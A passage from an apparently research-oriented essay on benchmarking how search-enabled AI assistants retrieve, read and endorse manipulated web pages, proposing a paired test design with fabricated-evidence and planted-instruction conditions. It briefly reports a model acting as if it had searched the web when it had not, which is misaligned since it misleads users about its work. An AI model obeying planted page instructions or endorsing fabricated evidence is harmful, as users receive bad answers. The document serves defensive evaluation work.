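A test that hands the page to the model would give 30% for the old model and 15% for the new one, correctly showing that the new model is harder to fool. But users get 50% more bad answers than at the start, because the seller has become better at getting the page read. A test with only harmless pages would find no bad answers of this kind in any of the three cases.

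Existing tests measure different parts of this chain:

| Test | Chance retrieved | Chance read | Chance endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, SafeSearch, SearchGEO | No, guaranteed | No, guaranteed | Yes |
| Synthetic Web | No, guaranteed | Only combined with endorsement | Only combined with reading |
| HAE-GEO | Yes, in a closed collection | Only combined with endorsement | Only combined with reading |
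| Yu and colleagues' misleading pages | Yes, with the researchers' rankers | No, guaranteed | Only citations and accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues' altered discussions | Yes, with real search results | No, guaranteed | Yes, as mentions in reports |
| Liu and colleagues' live articles | Only the combined result | Only the combined result | Only the combined result |

Kong and colleagues' experiment belongs with those in the first row even though its pages were live, because the researchers gave the assistants the addresses and told them to open every page.

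Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by an endorsement rate from another works only if both rates describe the same kind of page. A page that answers a question directly may be both easier to find and more convincing, while Yu and colleagues' misleading pages hardly ranked at all. Multiplying their retrieval rate by SearchGEO's endorsement rate would combine results for different kinds of page, and the product would not describe any real page.

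### Average behavior, worst cases and comparisons

Estimating how often users will get bad answers requires questions and pages in realistic proportions. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release. Their sample of ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models failed on them predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. The study did not concern manipulated web pages, but a search test made only of adversarial content could mislead in the same way.

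For search, the realistic proportion of adversarial content is hard to find. *GEO-Flag* (2026), which audited pages from Google Search and Gemini, notes that live pages carry no label showing whether anyone optimized them. The audit also got usable text from only about 10,100 of 13,985 pages. In Tang and colleagues' study, the network's share of citations was more than four times as large under the loosest definition as under the strictest.

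When manipulated pages are rare, a random sample also wastes most of its questions. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a manipulated page reaches the model in 0.5% of searches and the model endorses it 20% of the time. A test of 10,000 random questions would include about 50 such pages and produce about 10 failures, and chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15. A tester could instead run 1,000 questions that all include a manipulated page, see about 200 failures, and multiply:

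0.5% × 20% = 0.1% of all searches

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rare failures this way, by oversampling the dangerous cases and then correcting for the oversampling. This gives a steadier estimate from a tenth as many questions. But if manipulated pages actually reach the model in 2% of searches, the estimate is four times too low. Testers should therefore publish the endorsement rate and the assumed share of affected searches separately, so that others can replace the assumption later.

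A test meant to find worst cases needs nearly the opposite mix. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. The test should therefore contain a lot of persuasive false evidence, including several sources that seem independent, and should let the writer revise pages after seeing the model's answers. It should also include planted instructions. Ordinary pages are still necessary as competition, but their proportion needn't be realistic. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens.

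To compare models, a tester needs to give them all the same adversarial pages, with a wide enough range of difficulty that the models don't all pass or all fail. Pages tuned against one model make it look worse than the others, so a tester who uses tuned pages should allow the attacker the same number of attempts against each model and keep those results separate from the results on the shared pages.

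A comparison also needs more than one task. In HAE-GEO, turning on explicit reasoning made both tested models endorse fewer invented brands. In FORGE, it made two other models recommend them more often, by 18 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The FORGE models were small and couldn't search for more evidence, which may explain the different result. Someone choosing settings for a product could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test they read.

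### A paired design

The most informative design would give every model the same questions and the same background of saved real pages, then change only what the tester adds:

1. nothing
2. ordinary synthetic pages
3. honestly optimized pages
4. pages with fabricated evidence

HAE-GEO comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial content, because Bi and colleagues changed only how the false pages presented their claims. They also gave each condition its own search cache so that pages couldn't leak from one to another. But their clean condition has no added pages, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of extra pages pushing others out of the results. Adding equal numbers of harmless pages would separate the two. It would also show whether the models that handle clutter best are the ones that resist manipulation, which is the main open question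 about tests that include only harmless content.

A smaller part of the test could use generated pages to cover events after the model's training. Shah and Ozgur describe their generated web as a complement to tests on real pages.

Sorting pages into the four conditions takes some care. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes four checks for separating optimization from manipulation:

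- The facts and their qualifications are still true.
- A reader can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs the reader and gives no hidden commands to the model.
- It discloses any commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly.

An accurate but undisclosed advert fails only the last check, so it needs its own label. Testers should also check the pages they intend to be honest. Kong and colleagues' software compared the numbers in each rewritten description with the product's specifications, and flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics. If testers had used that method to write their honest pages, those pages would have been full of fabricated evidence.

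Tests should also vary the amount of manipulation. *DeepStress* (2026) provides a useful method, in which software decides separately whether each synthetic search result comes from a trustworthy source, is relevant and is correct, using probabilities that the tester sets. The results include false pages from respectable-looking sources and accurate pages from poor ones, so a model can't succeed by judging the source alone. For fabricated evidence, testers could reasonably start by trying both one and three manipulated results per search, with copies of one source in some runs and apparently independent sources in others.

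Some runs should include the added pages only when the search system retrieves them, to measure retrieval. Others should always include them, so that there are enough cases to measure endorsement. In both, the tester should record which pages the model received, opened and endorsed. The tester should also shuffle the order of the pages. On ChatGPT, CORE's pages came first 73.8% of the time with the links in one order and 93.8% of the time with the order reversed.

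Tests should run every condition, including the clean one, with filters on and off. *Passing the Test You Trained On* points out that an agent may fail its task when a filter wrongly removes harmless material, and that a detection score on a balanced set of examples doesn't show such failures. Tests should also cover milder measures. Luo and Chen moved pages from edited publications to the top of the results and pages that anyone can write to the bottom. This lowered the rate of fake recommendations from 50.4% to 42.1% on six models without removing any page.

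Finally, the test should include real products, laws and events that are newer than the model's training data, to identify models that reject everything unfamiliar. The pages about them should be as good as the pages about the invented ones.

The full design takes 12,000 runs per model: 200 questions, ten page conditions (clean, plus three kinds of added page at three doses each), filters on and off, and three repeats. A tester with less money could keep all the kinds of page and test fewer doses, since existing tests lack the comparison between harmless and false pages.

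### What the design could not predict

Such a test would estimate what a model does when it encounters certain pages, but not how many people will publish them, on which subjects, or how a commercial search engine will rank them. Even a writer who revises pages during the test has a fixed budget and a deadline, while a seller can keep trying for as long as the product makes money. Publishers also react to the models people use, so releasing the model that did best could change the pages it encounters.

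Small differences between the test and the real product can also make a forecast inaccurate. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but measured 35.2 after release, mainly because their copy of the product's environment was not exact. Search testers could also check their forecasts after release by putting their questions to the live product every few months and recording which manipulated pages it finds.
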